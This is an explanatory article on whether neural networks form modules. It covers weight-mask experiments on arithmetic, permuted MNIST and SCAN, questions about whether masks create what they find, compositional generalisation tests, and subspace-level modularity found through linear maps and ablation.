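The feedforward network behaved as if each mask held one complete operation. With only the addition mask's weights left, it added in 99% of cases when instructed to multiply, and with only the multiplication mask's weights, it multiplied in 98% of cases when instructed to add. The LSTM's masks separated the operations less cleanly. With only the addition mask's weights and an instruction to multiply, the LSTM added 21% of the time, and 75% of its answers were neither the sum nor the product.

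Inverting the masks gave less tidy results:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on addition | Accuracy on multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Those for multiplication | 20% | 17% |
| LSTM | Those for addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Those for multiplication | 1% | 2% |

The best evidence for specialisation would be a double dissociation, in which removing the weights for either addition or multiplication damages only that operation. This holds for one of the two operations in the feedforward network and for neither in the LSTM.

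This test is harsh, though, because inverting a mask also removes the weights in the input and output layers that both operations need, which could disable both even if the hidden layers were perfectly separate. Removing only the weights that only one of the operations uses would be fairer. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks have some bias towards specialisation, but that the separation may be too weak to stop one operation from interfering with the other.

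### The same operation with separate inputs and outputs

The test for reuse is the double-addition task from the adder example, in which a network computes a+b and c+d. Both pairs of numbers come from the same range, so a single adder would work equally well for both.

Csordás and colleagues ran the feedforward network once for each pair, with the other pair's inputs set to zero, so that it could use one adder for both. They gave the LSTM six steps. In one version it received both pairs at every step and could process them in any order. In the other it received the first pair for three steps and then the second pair for three. They trained one mask on a+b and another on c+d, and inverted each. The table gives the accuracy that remained. Guessing would score 1%.

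| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on a+b | Accuracy on c+d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those for a+b | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Those for c+d | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | Those for a+b | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, both pairs together | Those for c+d | 99% | 2% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Those for a+b | 4% | 96% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | Those for c+d | 99% | 3% |

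This clear double dissociation is evidence against reuse, because losing a shared adder would have ruined both sums. The masks also overlapped very little. Presenting the pairs one at a time, which removes any reason to compute both sums at once, made no real difference.

The task itself guarantees part of the result, because the two pairs connect to different neurons in the first and last layers and so cannot share weights there. Removing the weights for a+b cuts off its inputs, so its failure is weak evidence of where the adding happens. The fact that c+d still works is more informative.

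Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the hidden layers alone, keeping all the input and output weights that the full task needs. When they removed the hidden weights for a+b from the LSTM that received both pairs together, accuracy was 16% on a+b and 97% on c+d. In the feedforward network, the figures were 7% and 62%. The two additions still depend on different hidden weights, but they are less separate in the feedforward network than the first test suggested.

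Masks that rarely overlap could also mean that the method is bad at detecting shared weights. To check this, the researchers edited a trained feedforward network by copying one pair's input and output weights over the other's. The hidden layers then could not distinguish the pairs, and the two masks overlapped almost completely in those layers. The edited network also shows that one set of hidden weights can serve both pairs, although ordinary training did not produce such a solution.

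### Shuffled digits

The third experiment tests whether a network reuses old weights when it learns a series of related tasks. In permuted MNIST, each task uses the usual handwritten digits with their pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. Once a network has learned one arrangement, it could handle the next by changing only its first layer to undo the new order.

Csordás and colleagues trained a network on eleven arrangements in turn, this time training the weights and the mask together. After each task, they froze the weights that the mask had kept, gave the others new random values, and started a new mask. They always reset the first layer to leave room for learning the new arrangement. A network that reused everything it could would share 100% of its later layers.

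The later layers shared less than 20% of their weights with earlier tasks while plenty of weights were free. Sharing rose only when free weights ran out. This happened first in the output layer, which connects 64 neurons to ten digits and so has only 640 weights.

The researchers could also make the network share weights between tasks. They started each new mask with a probability of about 0.88 of keeping a weight from an earlier task, and about 0.27 for an unused weight. The network then reused many more of its later weights. This method is hard to apply elsewhere because the experimenter has to know beforehand which weights are worth reusing.

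### Location matters more than the operation

Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are than on whether two operations are alike. Addition and multiplication share weights where they use the same input and output neurons, while two identical additions with separate inputs and outputs share almost none. They suspect that routing data from different places to a common part is hard for networks. They also found weights exclusive to particular cases in tests on text commands, school mathematics and photographs.

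The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the mask penalty for the feedforward networks was four times as strong in the double addition experiment as in the addition and multiplication experiment. A stronger penalty tends to leave smaller masks with less overlap. But the LSTMs showed the same overall pattern with the same penalty in both experiments, so the difference in penalty probably does not explain the result.

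A useful further baseline would be a network that adds one pair of numbers and multiplies another, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. Its masks would show how much two different operations share in that arrangement. If they shared as little as two additions do, the similarity of the operations would have no effect on sharing.

### Whether masks create what they find

Removing weights can train a network, so a mask search might build a module that was not there before. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, kept networks' random initial weights fixed and trained only a mask. An untrained network gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, but with a trained mask it reached 95.3%. When they also gave all the weights in a layer the same size and rescaled them to make up for the removed ones, accuracy rose to 98.0%, slightly above the 97.7% from training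 the weights in the usual way. They call masks that work on untrained networks "supermasks".

Supermasks are not limited to easy tasks. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, searched a large image network with random weights and found a subnetwork that classifies ImageNet photographs as well as a smaller network with trained weights. They explain this by the number of subnetworks available. If each of $S$ subnetworks has a tiny chance $q$ of doing the task well, the chance that none of them does is roughly

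$$(1-q)^S$$

If $q$ is one in a billion and there are ten billion subnetworks, the chance that none of them works is about 0.005%. A network with only 34 weights has about 17 billion subnetworks, and real networks have millions of weights. Subnetworks overlap, so they are not independent as the formula assumes, but the formula still shows why a large random network is likely to contain something useful.

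The closest parallel to the permuted MNIST experiment is in *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020). Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues found a separate mask for each of 2,500 pixel arrangements in one network with fixed random weights. The network had learned nothing about digits before the search, so finding an accurate mask does not by itself show that a network had already learned a module for the task.

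Csordás and colleagues gave several replies to the result by Zhou's group. They argued that because their networks are well trained, the easiest way to do well on a subset of the training examples should be to select the weights that already handle it. They also noted that supermasks had done worse on harder tasks. The ImageNet result weakens the second reply, because it shows that a large enough random network can contain good subnetworks for a hard task too.

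They also ran a more direct test, applying a mask to about half of a network's layers and leaving the others whole. If masking had created a new way of doing the task, the masked layers should produce activations that the whole layers cannot use. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case, including a Transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) and an image classifier.

The exception was a large feedforward network on double addition with its early layers masked. It appears to be the same size as the network in the main experiment. The researchers suggest that it combines several pathways to the answer and that masking cut some of them in half. A smaller network, with 800 neurons per layer, passed the test.

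Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used random networks as a control in a study of larger models. They trained networks to find the odd one out among four images or sentences, a task that requires two separate judgements, such as whether one shape is inside another and whether the two touch. They then looked for a mask that selects weights able to make one judgement but not the other. They found such masks in random networks too, but removing the selected weights did not disable that judgement alone, as removing a module should. In the image network ResNet-50, performance on both judgements fell to chance. In BERT-Small, a small language model, the judgement that should have failed often survived while the other failed.

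Trained networks more often lost the targeted judgement and kept the other. Most results differed significantly from those of random networks, but three did not, including one for a judgement about the number of shapes. This suggests that removing weights is a better test of a module than checking whether the kept weights work alone.

By that standard, the evidence from double addition is strong. When the researchers removed the weights for a+b, the network could still compute c+d. The mask had never been trained on c+d, so the mask search could not have built the remaining adder. The evidence from addition and multiplication is weaker, because removing the weights for one operation usually damaged both.

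### Spare copies and the size of a mask

A mask identifies a set of weights that is enough for a task, but other weights in the same network may also be able to do it. When Csordás and colleagues removed the hidden weights for one of two additions and left the input and output layers unmasked, the network still scored around 90% on both. They conclude that the network contains an ensemble of subnetworks, each able to solve the problem fairly well, and say that the cause is unclear.

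In the stricter test of the hidden layers, removing the weights for a+b reduced the feedforward network's accuracy on a+b to 7%, while its accuracy on c+d stayed at 62%. This difference suggests that the two sums relied on different weights to begin with. If the network had used one adder for both pairs and switched to a spare subnetwork when the researchers removed that adder, the spare should have restored both sums equally.

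Redundancy also appears in much larger networks. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) finds that several partly overlapping subnetworks of a large vision model can produce similar behaviour, and suggests that a search should report a range of plausible subnetworks instead of a single correct one. If several subnetworks can do the same job, two searches for that job may return different weights, so the overlap between the subnetworks found for two tasks can understate how much the tasks share.

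Csordás and colleagues tested how repeatable their masks are by training two for the same task, telling apart two classes of photographs. The average IoU over 100 such comparisons was 93%. Dropout encourages redundancy, and this image network was trained without it, so masks may not be equally stable in other networks. The experiment with copied weights is more relevant to double addition, because two separately trained masks in that experiment selected nearly the same hidden weights.

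The size of a mask also depends on the penalty. Too weak a penalty keeps weights that the task does not need, which makes two tasks seem to share more than they do, while too strong a penalty removes weights that the task does need. Khanna, Vaidyanath and Velu (2023), in *Differentiable Weight Masks for Domain Transfer*, used the same kind of mask on the last layer of an image classifier and found the penalty crucial for removing a large share of the weights. Subnetwork probing, a related method that *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies to a Transformer, penalises the number of weights kept instead of the logits, so its masks may differ in size.

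To choose the penalty's strength, Csordás and colleagues first train a mask on the full task. They increase the penalty until accuracy starts to drop, then lower it until accuracy is adequate, for example above 95% of the original. In their tests on addition and multiplication, the results were not very sensitive to the exact value, and the same value worked for networks of different sizes. The main findings are therefore unlikely to depend on one particular setting, but the number of weights a task "uses" is still the number left at a particular penalty.

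### From small networks to large models

The arithmetic networks had far more weights than they needed. Each pair of numbers has 10,000 possible combinations, while the connections between just two of the feedforward network's hidden layers contain four million weights, so the network had ample room to learn addition twice. Networks too small to learn a task well tend to share more weights, so Csordás and colleagues chose large ones to rule out sharing caused by lack of space. On permuted MNIST, sharing also rose when the free weights ran out. A language model has to fit a great many skills into its weights, so it may need to reuse them more than these smaller networks did.

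Large models are also harder to test by removal. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied circuits, small sets of a model's components and connections that supposedly carry out one behaviour. Researchers usually judge a circuit by replacing the signals from the rest of the model and checking whether the model's output stays close to the original. But the replacement also changes the circuit's inputs, so a circuit can score well by producing a similar output from these artificial inputs, even if the intact model works differently.

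To see how often this misleads, Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They first tested circuits found by four automatic search methods in pretrained language models. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better usual score reproduced the model's behaviour less well on new prompts. They also made variations of a known circuit for comparing years. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the variation with the better score was the worse of the two in 4.4% of pairs. When the replacements were zeros, this happened in 53.4% of pairs, and the variation with the better score was on average about 26 percentage points less accurate.

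Weight masks also replace what they remove with zeros, so they may face a similar problem. Training a mask on a large model could select weights that work well in the stripped-down network rather than the ones the full model relies on. The figures from Geng's group do not carry over directly, because the group replaced whole signals between components, while a weight mask removes individual weights.

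One partial safeguard is to test whether a circuit is both sufficient and necessary for a task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) checks that a circuit works when averages replace the rest of the model's activity, and that removing the circuit destroys performance. Its circuits pass both checks, yet the paper describes them as "by no means maximally faithful" to what the model does internally.

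## Whether networks build answers from reusable parts

A network can have a separate part for each operation and still fail to combine them. Suppose it has learned a×b and c+d with separate weights. To compute (c+d)×e, it has to send the sum to the part that multiplies, in a form that part can use. Training only on a×b and c+d doesn't reward the network for learning either the connection or the compatible form.

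Tests of systematic generalisation check for reusable parts directly, by giving the network combinations it did not see in training. The network should succeed if it builds its answers from such parts and fail if it learned each combination separately.

### "Jump" without "jump twice"

The best-known test is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* to see whether recurrent networks can combine familiar words in new ways. The network translates simplified English commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, because "opposite left" means turning left twice before acting. SCAN's 13 words can form 20,910 commands.

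When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Networks trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% right. The test commands were new, but their pieces had appeared many times in other commands.

The "add jump" split is much harder. The training set contains "jump" only as a one-word command, along with every command that uses "walk", "run" or "look" instead. The test set contains commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". The best network got 1.2% of these right.

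The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the training set, where JUMP appears in the answer to only one command. LTURN also appears in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the network learns how to use it in longer sequences.

The network had also failed to represent "jump" like the other verbs. Lake and Baroni compared its internal representations of commands on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The closest command to "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the closest to "jump" was "run", at 0.15. Training on eight additional, longer "jump" commands raised accuracy to 38%, and training on 32 raised it to 88%. A network with a general rule for "twice" should not need so many examples of one verb.

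### A missed analogy or no rule at all

Csordás and colleagues distinguish two explanations for this failure. The network may have learned the right rules, such as "twice" meaning "do it again", but not that "jump" works like the other verbs. Or it may have learned no such rules, only patterns that indicate when to produce each action. In that case it would need new weights for each new combination.

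Both explanations predict that the network will fail on "jump twice", so the usual test can't distinguish between them. Csordás and colleagues therefore trained an LSTM and a Transformer on examples from the whole of SCAN, including longer "jump" commands. This training data contained all the evidence needed to treat "jump" like other verbs. The researchers then trained a mask on the "add jump" training set, leaving the word representations unmasked.

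If a network uses the same weights for "twice" with every verb, the mask should keep those weights because "walk twice" needs them, so "jump twice" should still work. But accuracy on the held-out "jump" commands was far lower than with a mask trained on all the data. The mask had removed almost half of the weights leading to JUMP in the LSTM's output layer. The researchers conclude that a missed analogy can't be the only problem, and that the networks had probably learned patterns instead of reusable rules.

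They found a similar result on the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school-level questions written as text. They trained Transformers on five kinds of question, including sorting numbers and solving linear equations, at all levels of difficulty. Applying masks trained on the easy questions reduced accuracy on the hard ones. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard sets also contain some easy questions.

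Their last experiment used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photograph. They trained masks on nine classes at a time, keeping the output weights for the missing class so that the network could still predict it. Accuracy on that class fell by 40% to 60% in a simple convolutional network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper one, while accuracy on the other classes changed little. Without the weights used only for airplanes, the networks tended to misclassify airplanes as birds or ships, whose photographs often have the same blue background.

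### What a missing weight can show

Because of the penalty, a mask can discard any part of a general rule that its training examples don't use, so a removed weight is only limited evidence that the network lacks such a rule. For example, suppose a network adds numbers column by column and carries when necessary. A mask trained only on sums like 12+34, which need no carrying, would remove the weights for carrying. The masked network would then fail on 17+25, even though the original network had a general rule.

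This could explain some of the drop on the Mathematics Dataset, where hard questions may need steps that easy ones don't. It is a weaker objection to the SCAN result, because the commands with other verbs use every rule that the held-out commands need.

Still, a network could have one part for "twice" with a separate channel through it for each verb. No example in the mask's training set uses that part for "jump", so the mask could remove the channel for "jump" and keep the others. The SCAN result is good evidence that "jump" does not share all its weights with other verbs, but it can't distinguish a shared part with separate channels from a set of unrelated patterns.

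When a network has spare copies, the mask may also keep a narrow way of producing an answer and remove a general one. In early SCAN tests, the word representations were so large that the network had many interchangeable ways to read its input, and the mask removed the whole input layer. The researchers fixed this by using smaller representations.

The masked networks also did somewhat better on the held-out commands than networks trained only on the "add jump" set. Masking therefore didn't remove everything they had learned from longer "jump" commands, so the network may have learned something between general rules and separate patterns.

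The CIFAR-10 result is the least relevant to composition, because no rule defines airplanes in terms of the other classes. Training a mask without airplanes also doesn't reward keeping the weights that distinguish them from birds. The result shows that some weights are specialised, which is compatible with either explanation of the SCAN results.

### Looking for the steps of a task

Lepori and colleagues object that the SCAN experiment did not look for the weights behind a single step, such as a general "repeat" operation. They searched for such steps in their own odd-one-out study. In one of its tasks, three of the four images show one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth breaks this rule. A network could compare each image with stored templates, or judge "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results.

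The networks reached more than 99% accuracy on the full task. The researchers trained a mask on one judgement, then tested the masked network on two kinds of example. In one, the odd image broke only the "inside" part of the rule, and in the other, it broke only the "touching" part. If the network has a separate subnetwork for "inside", a network masked for "inside" should do better on the "inside" examples than on the "touching" ones. Removing that subnetwork from the full network should have the opposite effect.

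Most results in two large image networks and BERT-Small fitted this prediction, although the random-network controls weaken some of them. The separation was often incomplete. In one task, ResNet-50 had a compact part for detecting whether shapes touched, but the computation for counting them was more spread out. BERT-Small was tested on grammatical agreement, such as matching a singular subject with a singular verb. Its parts were more consistently separate when it had been pretrained on general text, but pretraining had no such benefit on image tasks.

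These findings are compatible with the SCAN result. Lepori and colleagues show that a network can have separate parts for two steps of one task, which is evidence of specialisation. They did not test whether the same "inside" part would work in a different task, or whether the network could combine its judgements in a new way. They acknowledge that the link between such parts and systematic generalisation is unclear.

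They also point out that a system can have the right parts and still fail, so a wrong answer does not prove that the parts are missing. For example, a system with separate parts for colour and shape might call a blue circle red because it assigns blue a very low probability.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried to combine the parts. They trained a Transformer on ten operations on strings of symbols, such as copying or reversing. For each operation, they trained a mask over neurons instead of weights to find a circuit that could perform it. They had checked the method on small Transformers compiled from hand-written programs, where it found every relevant neuron. A similar check would help with SCAN. If a mask also broke "jump twice" in a network compiled to follow general rules, the drop in accuracy would not be evidence that a trained network relies on patterns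 instead of rules.

Most of the circuit for copying lay inside the circuits for other operations, which may mean that those operations reuse it. Most pairs of circuits had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.20 to 0.30, but this is weak evidence of sharing, because two random sets the size of the largest circuit, which kept 39% of the neurons, would have an IoU of about 0.24. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its ends and moving its first symbol to the end overlapped more, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42.

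Mondorf and colleagues also merged the circuit for repeating a string with the one for reversing it. Neither circuit alone could perform "echo", which copies a string and adds its last symbol again. The merged circuit, with the neurons of both, succeeded 78% of the time. This could be composition, but the full network had already learned to echo, and merging may only have restored enough of the neurons it used for that. Adding an equal number of random neurons instead would be a useful comparison.

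### Parts that represent the same thing differently

A network can also fail to combine parts that each work on their own. *CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) shows this with a task that uses eight symbols, written as numbers, and a set of functions, written as letters. Each function is an arbitrary table that maps every symbol to a symbol, with no two symbols mapped to the same one. Given the input "d a b 3", the network must apply b to 3, then a to the result, then d to that result.

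The researchers divided the functions into two groups. In one version of the task, each training example uses functions from a single group, while the test examples alternate between groups. The other version does the reverse. Both training sets also include every function by itself, so a network can learn each function's table and see every symbol. The results table gives the average accuracy on the new combinations, where guessing would score 12.5%.

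| Network | Trained within groups, tested across them | Trained across groups, tested within them |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 100% | 95% |
| Transformer | 75% | 21% |
| Neural data router | 75% | 34% |

The neural data router is a Transformer modified to help it direct information between steps. All three networks were essentially perfect on new examples of the kind they had trained on. Individual runs varied widely around the averages of 75%, and only 20% of the Transformers and 32% of the neural data routers got above 95%.

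To find the cause, Csordás and colleagues compared how a network represented the same symbol after different functions had produced it. In one failed run, the network had two representations of the symbol 6, one for each group of functions. A function from one group had never received the other group's version of 6 during training, so it could not use that version reliably. In successful runs, every function produced the same representation of a given symbol.

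As with the missed analogy in SCAN, the network has learned the functions but represents their inputs in the wrong way. This supports the suspicion that sending data from different places to a common part is hard for networks.

In a third version of the task, some functions received results from both groups during training, which encouraged the groups to use the same representations. The neural data router reached 100% only when half of the 32 functions were shared in this way and each received six of the eight symbols from both groups. The researchers consider this much overlap unrealistic for real tasks, where functions are more complex.

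### Where SCAN-type failures stand

By 2021, several specialised methods had solved the "add jump" split, according to *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021), but ordinary networks still struggled. The same was true of a test from *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) that holds out combinations of familiar words, such as "around right", so the problem was not just learning a new verb. A high score on SCAN is limited evidence of composition. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that overly simple models can do well on it without composing anything.

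*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reproduced the original failure, with small two-layer Transformers scoring zero on "add jump" under all four training schedules. But *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) found that an ordinary network can succeed with different training data.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, measured how much the variety of the training data matters. They made 120 versions of the SCAN training set, nearly all about the same size, with different numbers of invented verbs and sentence structures. Small Transformers trained with ten invented verbs and no added structures got about 3% of the held-out "jump" commands right, while those trained with ninety invented verbs got 93%. Accuracy on held-out structures rose similarly when the training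 set contained more kinds of structure.

Moisio and colleagues saw the same effect on COGS, where a network translates English sentences into logical formulas. Phrases like "a cat on a mat" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. Accuracy rose from 2% to 73% when the researchers added other kinds of noun phrase and more verb tenses, and to 92% with two invented kinds of phrase. Adding 60% more sentences without new structures made no real difference. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) likewise found that image models need more varied concepts, not just more data of the same kind.

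A plausible explanation is that a network can easily learn separate patterns for four verbs, but a shared rule is easier to learn when there are ninety. Results for large language models are mixed, even though they train on far more varied text than SCAN.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on several such tests. On SCAN commands that need longer action sequences than any in training, the models scored 12% and 18%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised the best score to 23%. Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network had scored 21% on this test in 2017. The language models scored 81% and 82% on COGS, so their difficulty with longer sequences does not extend to every new combination.

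Training specifically for composition can also leave large gaps. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented a network trained on many small invented languages, in which words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them. They described its best version as perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, tested that version on 100 new queries, varying which words stood for which colours. It got 51 queries right under every assignment of words to colours, and 25 wrong under every assignment. It could learn a word for repeating something two to eight times, the range in its training, but not once or nine times. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new version without rules of length four, it could not reliably learn to repeat something four times.

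Some larger models showed similar gaps. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) asked language models to design simple automata, which read a string of symbols and accept or reject it. The models succeeded when the rule concerned only the positions of symbols, but failed under direct prompting when they also had to satisfy a rule about order. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 made similar errors. Newer models have replaced both, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models.

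Even a perfect score would not show that a network reuses its parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas give the example of a four-sentence language, which a system could handle perfectly by storing each sentence separately. Researchers could test whether varied data lead to reuse by repeating the SCAN mask experiment on networks trained with few and with many invented verbs. If variety makes verbs share weights, a mask trained without longer "jump" commands should do much less damage to the networks that learned many verbs.

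## Modules that lie in directions of activity, not in separate neurons

The tests so far were mostly designed to find modules made of separate sets of neurons or weights. But a network could also keep two computations apart by using different patterns of activity across the same neurons, and these tests could miss such modules. Every neuron would seem to take part in both computations, even though the computations never interfere with each other.

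### Two jobs in the same two neurons

Suppose a network computes two unrelated quantities, x and y, and stores them in two neurons with the activations

$$h_1=x-y,\qquad h_2=x+y$$

If x is 3 and y is 1, the activations are h₁ = x − y = 2 and h₂ = x + y = 4. Both neurons respond to both quantities, so assigning one neuron to each quantity doesn't separate them. Later layers can still recover x as (h₁ + h₂)/2 and y as (h₂ − h₁)/2. If an experimenter sets the first neuron to zero, both formulas give 2, so both recovered values are wrong.

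On a graph with one axis per neuron, a change in x moves the network's state along the direction (1, 1), and a change in y moves it along (−1, 1). These directions are perpendicular, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes one axis follow x alone and the other follow y alone. The experimenter can then set the coordinate on the x-axis to zero and rotate back. The activations become −1 and 1, which later layers read as x = 0 and y = 1, so only x is lost. The modules here are subspaces, meaning single directions or sets of directions.

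A rotation preserves angles, so it can't separate directions that are not perpendicular. If h₁ is x + y and h₂ is y, the directions for x and y are 45 degrees apart. A more general linear map can separate them by subtracting h₂ from h₁, which gives x.

In superposition, by contrast, a network represents more features than it has neurons. If the two neurons also had to store an unrelated third quantity, no linear map could separate all three, because two neurons provide only two independent directions. Distributed coding only means that many neurons together represent a feature. In the example, x and y are both distributed but easy to separate. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) point out in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that neither superposition nor distributed coding determines whether a network can lose one computation and keep another.

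### Why clusters of neurons appear in some networks

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering a direction or judging which of two stimuli is stronger. A separate input indicated which task to perform. Many networks developed clusters of neurons specialised for certain tasks, and silencing a cluster mainly impaired performance on those tasks.

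The activation function, which turns a neuron's total input into its activation, mattered most. Most networks with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive, had more than five clusters. But most with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, had only two, the minimum the clustering method allowed.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained similar networks on 15 tasks and concluded that tanh networks have clusters too, but that these don't line up with individual neurons. They suggest that computations which might interfere need perpendicular patterns of activity. Two patterns are perpendicular if multiplying each neuron's activation in one by its activation in the other, then adding up the products, gives zero. If activations can't be negative, this happens only when no neuron is active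 in both patterns, so the computations need separate neurons. With tanh, positive and negative products can cancel, as they do for (1, 1) and (−1, 1), so the computations can share neurons.

This may not be the whole explanation, because Yang's group also found few clusters in networks whose activation function was tanh with negative values replaced by zero.

### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues devised a way to search for these hidden modules. They multiply a network's hidden state $h$ by a matrix $Q$ and split the result into three blocks:

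$$Qh=[\,z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{res}}\,]$$

The first two blocks should support tasks A and B, and the residual, $z_{\text{res}}$, holds everything else. The type of matrix determines the level of modularity:

- **Neuron-level:** $Q$ only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- **Orthogonal:** $Q$ may rotate the axes, which preserves lengths and angles.
- **Linear:** $Q$ may be any invertible matrix, with a limit on how much more it stretches some directions than others.

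Each level includes the one before it. To find $Q$, the researchers freeze the network and train $Q$ together with two linear readouts. One readout must produce the answers to task A from $z_A$ alone, and the other the answers to task B from $z_B$ alone.

They then test the blocks by ablation. At every time step, they apply $Q$, set one block to zero, reverse the transformation and let the network continue. The double-dissociation index summarises the results:

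$$\mathrm{DDI}=\max\!\big(\min(\Delta_A^{\text{sel}},\Delta_B^{\text{sel}})-\max(\Delta_A^{\text{col}},\Delta_B^{\text{col}}),\;0\big)$$

Here $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ is the fall in accuracy on the task an ablation targets, and $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ is the fall on the other task. The index is the smaller of the two $\Delta^{\text{sel}}$ values minus the larger of the two $\Delta^{\text{col}}$ values.

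For example, one set of tanh networks received noisy motion and colour signals, and a context signal determined which one they had to report. Their accuracy was about 87% on both. Removing the motion block cut accuracy to 51% on motion and 84% on colour, while removing the colour block cut it to 56% on colour and 85% on motion. The smaller intended fall is 31 points and the larger collateral fall is 4, so the index is about 0.28. This is fairly close to the maximum of about 0.37, which is limited because guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy.

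The main experiment used 11 of Yang's tasks. The table compares responding in the direction opposite a stimulus with reporting the stronger of two stimuli, two tasks that supposedly share no computation.

| Activation function | Neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The neuron scores come from ranking neurons by how much more their activity varies in one task than in the other. A trained search for a better assignment of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. The maximum score is about 0.8, for a network reduced to guessing, because a random direction would count as correct a fifth of the time. The tanh networks therefore have substantial but incomplete separation that a search over neurons does not find.

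The linear map did slightly worse than the rotation in softplus networks. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the search doesn't always find the best solution. In the motion and colour networks, rotations scored near zero and only the linear map worked. Removing the residual from those networks lowered performance on both tasks by about 15 points, so the networks are not just two independent modules.

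### Whether a linear map could separate any two tasks

If a linear readout can extract two quantities from different directions of activity, an invertible map can give each its own axis. Separate readouts are therefore weak evidence of modules, and ablation is needed to test whether the network depends on those directions. In the motion and colour networks, Saha and colleagues found one direction that predicted the motion signal well and another, nearly perpendicular, that predicted the colour signal well. Removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so accuracy did not depend on either direction alone.

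The ablation criterion is much harder to satisfy. The researchers also tried to separate the task of reporting the stronger stimulus from two related tasks, one with a delay between the stimuli and one with distracting stimuli. The networks performed all of these tasks well, yet the best linear maps scored about 0.05 in softplus networks and essentially zero in tanh networks. Linear maps therefore can't separate every pair of tasks that a network can do. These cases are easy for the method to get right, though, because the tasks overlap by design. A stricter test would use two unrelated tasks that a network is known to entangle.

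In other controls, which used the motion and colour networks, the learned maps averaged 0.26, while random maps with the same amounts of stretching averaged 0.001. When the researchers shuffled the motion and colour answers before training new maps, the average was 0.01. Flexibility alone therefore doesn't produce the result.

All of these controls use trained networks, so they don't show that training created the separation. A fully untrained network can't serve as the control because it has no accuracy to lose. An experimenter could instead keep random recurrent weights fixed, train only the output weights, and look for a double dissociation, but Saha and colleagues report no such control.

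The restriction to linear maps is essential. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm. They found such maps even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task. When they swapped parts of the transformed state between inputs, the models' outputs changed as the algorithm predicted in 100% of cases. They note that requiring the maps to be linear avoids this problem.

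Even a linear intervention can mislead, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows with an example of three hidden neurons. The first copies the input x but has no effect on the output. The second is always zero but would affect the output if it became active. The third copies x and passes it to the output. Changing activity along a direction that weights the first two neurons equally can have the same effect as changing the third, even though only the third normally affects the output.

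The same thing can happen with ablation. Suppose the output is 2h₂ + h₃, and the activations h₁, h₂ and h₃ are x, 0 and x. Removing the activity along the shared direction changes them to x/2, −x/2 and x, so the output goes from x to zero. The ablation removes the answer even though h₃, the neuron that carries it, is unchanged, because it activates h₂, which is normally inactive. The controls with random maps and shuffled answers don't rule this out.

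The size of an effect can also depend on how researchers choose the direction. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied methods that learn which part of a language model's state to copy from one input to another. In one model reading film reviews, copying a single learned direction shifted the answer three times as far as replacing the whole input. Most of this kind of excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, rather than to produce a larger effect.

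Saha's readouts do not reward large ablation effects, but the researchers saved the version of each map that gave the largest intended falls in accuracy. The tanh score of 0.47 also matches the best result across the linear settings they tried. The score may therefore be somewhat too high, even though they measured it on new trials. Choosing the best setting can't explain the whole result, because the related tasks benefited from the same selection and still scored near zero.

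### What the vision and language results test

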